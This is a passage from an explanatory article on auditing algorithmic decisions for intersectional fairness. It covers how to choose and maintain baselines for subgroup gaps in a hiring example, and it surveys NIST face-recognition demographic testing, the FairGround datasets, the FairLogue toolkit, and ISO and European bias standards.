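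This is enough reason for the firm to review how it selects Black women and Black men, but it doesn't identify the cause or prove unlawful discrimination. If the finding about Black women had held from only one reference point, the firm would have had to defend that reference point on moral or legal grounds.

A firm that still wants a single score should name the subgroup the score describes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* points out that two audits can report the same accuracy for the worst-served group even when that group is different in each.

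### Keeping the baseline usable over time

Using the population rate as the baseline can make Black women's relative position seem to improve when only the mix of applicants has changed, as in the earlier example where 400 Black women apply next year instead of 100. SHADAC considers such changes unlikely to matter much for a whole state but riskier in smaller areas, and a single firm's applicant mix can change even faster.

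The auditor can remove the effect by weighting this year's selection rates by the first year's shares of applicants:

standardised rate = 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 49%

The gap for Black women is then 19 points in both years, which correctly shows no progress. But the population rate was a good choice because the firm could apply it to every group without adding places, and the standardised rate lacks that advantage. The firm now selects 580 of 1,300 applicants and would need 637 places to select 49% of them. The current population rate is therefore better for judging the current year, and the standardised rate is better for judging the trend.

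A baseline set by the best-off group needs a different remedy, because that group can change from year to year. An auditor can keep comparing against the original group, white women. The firm could then narrow the gap by selecting fewer of them, so the auditor can instead keep their original rate of 60% as a fixed standard. Johfre and Freese give similar advice for papers with several tables, where the lowest group may differ from one table to the next. One option they suggest is to choose the reference group from the first model and keep it throughout.

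Any fixed reference point eventually becomes outdated. When the auditor replaces it, publishing one year's results against both the old and new reference points lets readers connect the two series. The plan can set the date of the change in advance so that nobody can time it to hide a bad year.

The chance baseline, by contrast, needs recalculating for every audit. If half as many people applied next year in the same proportions, the worst gap from luck alone would average about 10 points instead of 7. If the model of a fair system is poor, a larger audit can also wrongly flag fair systems more often. When Jafta and colleagues used a model that left out harmless geographical clustering, it wrongly flagged 11.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 21.4% of those with 1,600.

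Auditors should also put an interval on the year-to-year change. If the firm raised its selection rate for Black women from 30% to 40%, with 100 applicants each year, the interval for the improvement would run from about −3 to +23 points. The firm would need more applicants, or several years of data, to show that the process had improved.

### Building shared reference scores

The firm had to invent its tolerance of 5 points because nobody has published the gaps at comparable firms. To build reference scores, a field would need common datasets with enough people in each subgroup, many systems scored in the same way, and published distributions of the results. An auditor could then report that a system's gap was larger than the gaps in, say, nine in ten similar systems.

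Each published score would need its chance baseline next to it. A worst gap of 30 points is far more than chance would produce in the hiring example, but less than the 35 points expected from a fair tool with sixteen subgroups of 25 people each. A distribution of scores also can't establish what is acceptable, because it only shows what is typical. If most firms in an industry discriminated, a discriminating firm could score near the middle.

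The closest working model comes from face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit and publishes their scores on its page *FRTE Demographics*, last updated with new results in March 2025. To measure false matches, in which a program mistakes two people for one, NIST compares high-quality photographs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 subgroups. NIST also sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, three in 100,000, so that developers can't gain an advantage by choosing a more cautious setting.

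NIST reports results against several reference points side by side. It divides the worst subgroup's false match rate by the best subgroup's, by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean, a kind of average that suits ratios. The same calculations for the firm's rejection rates would put the worst at 1.75 times the best and 1.27 times the arithmetic mean. Other columns in NIST's results compare regions with Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35.

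NIST doesn't say how large a ratio is acceptable, and it describes the summary measures as drafts. It summarises false negatives, in which a program fails to match two photographs of the same person, only by region of birth, so readers can't use that summary to check for intersectional gaps. Because NIST tests all the algorithms on the same population, comparing their scores avoids part of the problem of borrowed thresholds. The scores show only how the algorithms compare on NIST's photographs, so an airport with different cameras or travellers would still need its own audit.

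*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) describes FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets for decisions based on tables of data, such as hiring or lending, with software that prepares them in a standard way. The researchers combined the datasets with different choices of protected attributes to make 136 test cases. In each, they trained an ordinary model and seven models with fairness corrections, five times over, or 5,440 models in all. The gap in selection rates ranged from 0 to 1. Many corrections changed the scores by no more than 0.01, and no method was consistently the best.

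FairGround standardizes the data, its preparation and the comparison with an uncorrected model, which is most of what a shared reference needs. But in their experiments, Simson and colleagues reduced every protected attribute, or pair of attributes, to two groups. The choice of split can change the measured gap, which in the hiring example would be 21 points between Black women and everyone else but less than 2 between white men and everyone else. They also tested datasets with four or more protected attributes only one attribute at a time, so the datasets with the most possible intersections got no intersectional test. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. The software can keep the original categories, so other researchers could repeat the experiments with full subgroups.

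Evaluators can't use scores for single attributes in place of intersectional ones. When Zhang and colleagues added more attributes to existing fairness tests for language models, the ranking of the models often changed. Their benchmark lets the evaluator choose which attributes to combine. This is useful for a particular audit, but two evaluators can compare their results only if they use the same combinations.

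Toolkits have begun to standardise the calculations. FairLogue, by Souligne and Subbian, reports single-attribute and subgroup results together. In the glaucoma data, the gap in positive predictions was 10 points by race, 7 by gender and 20 by the two combined. The toolkit also includes the shuffling test, but the user still chooses the acceptable level of unfairness and the minimum subgroup size.

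Standards bodies have mostly worked on how to measure and report. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) published ISO/IEC 19795-10, which sets requirements for estimating and reporting how well face recognition and other biometric systems work for different demographic groups. It addresses several questions in the plan above, including group membership, statistical uncertainty and operating thresholds. But requiring evaluators to report a difference does not limit how large it can be. By early 2025, ISO had already listed the standard for revision.

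The European Union's AI Act relies on standards for much of its detail. In November 2026, the German standards institute DIN published an English draft of one on managing bias, prEN 18283, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and systems. Its scope includes bias that is unwanted by the companies that provide or deploy a system "according to their specification", so the company under audit may still set part of the baseline. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the European standards process, questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights.

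Auditors can publish data that others can reuse before a standard exists. The numbers of applicants and selections in each subgroup are enough to recalculate any gap from any reference point, along with its interval. If a few hundred employers published these counts for similar jobs, researchers could build a distribution for whichever score they preferred. Publication would have to be routine, though, because if only employers with small gaps took part, everyone else would look worse than they are.
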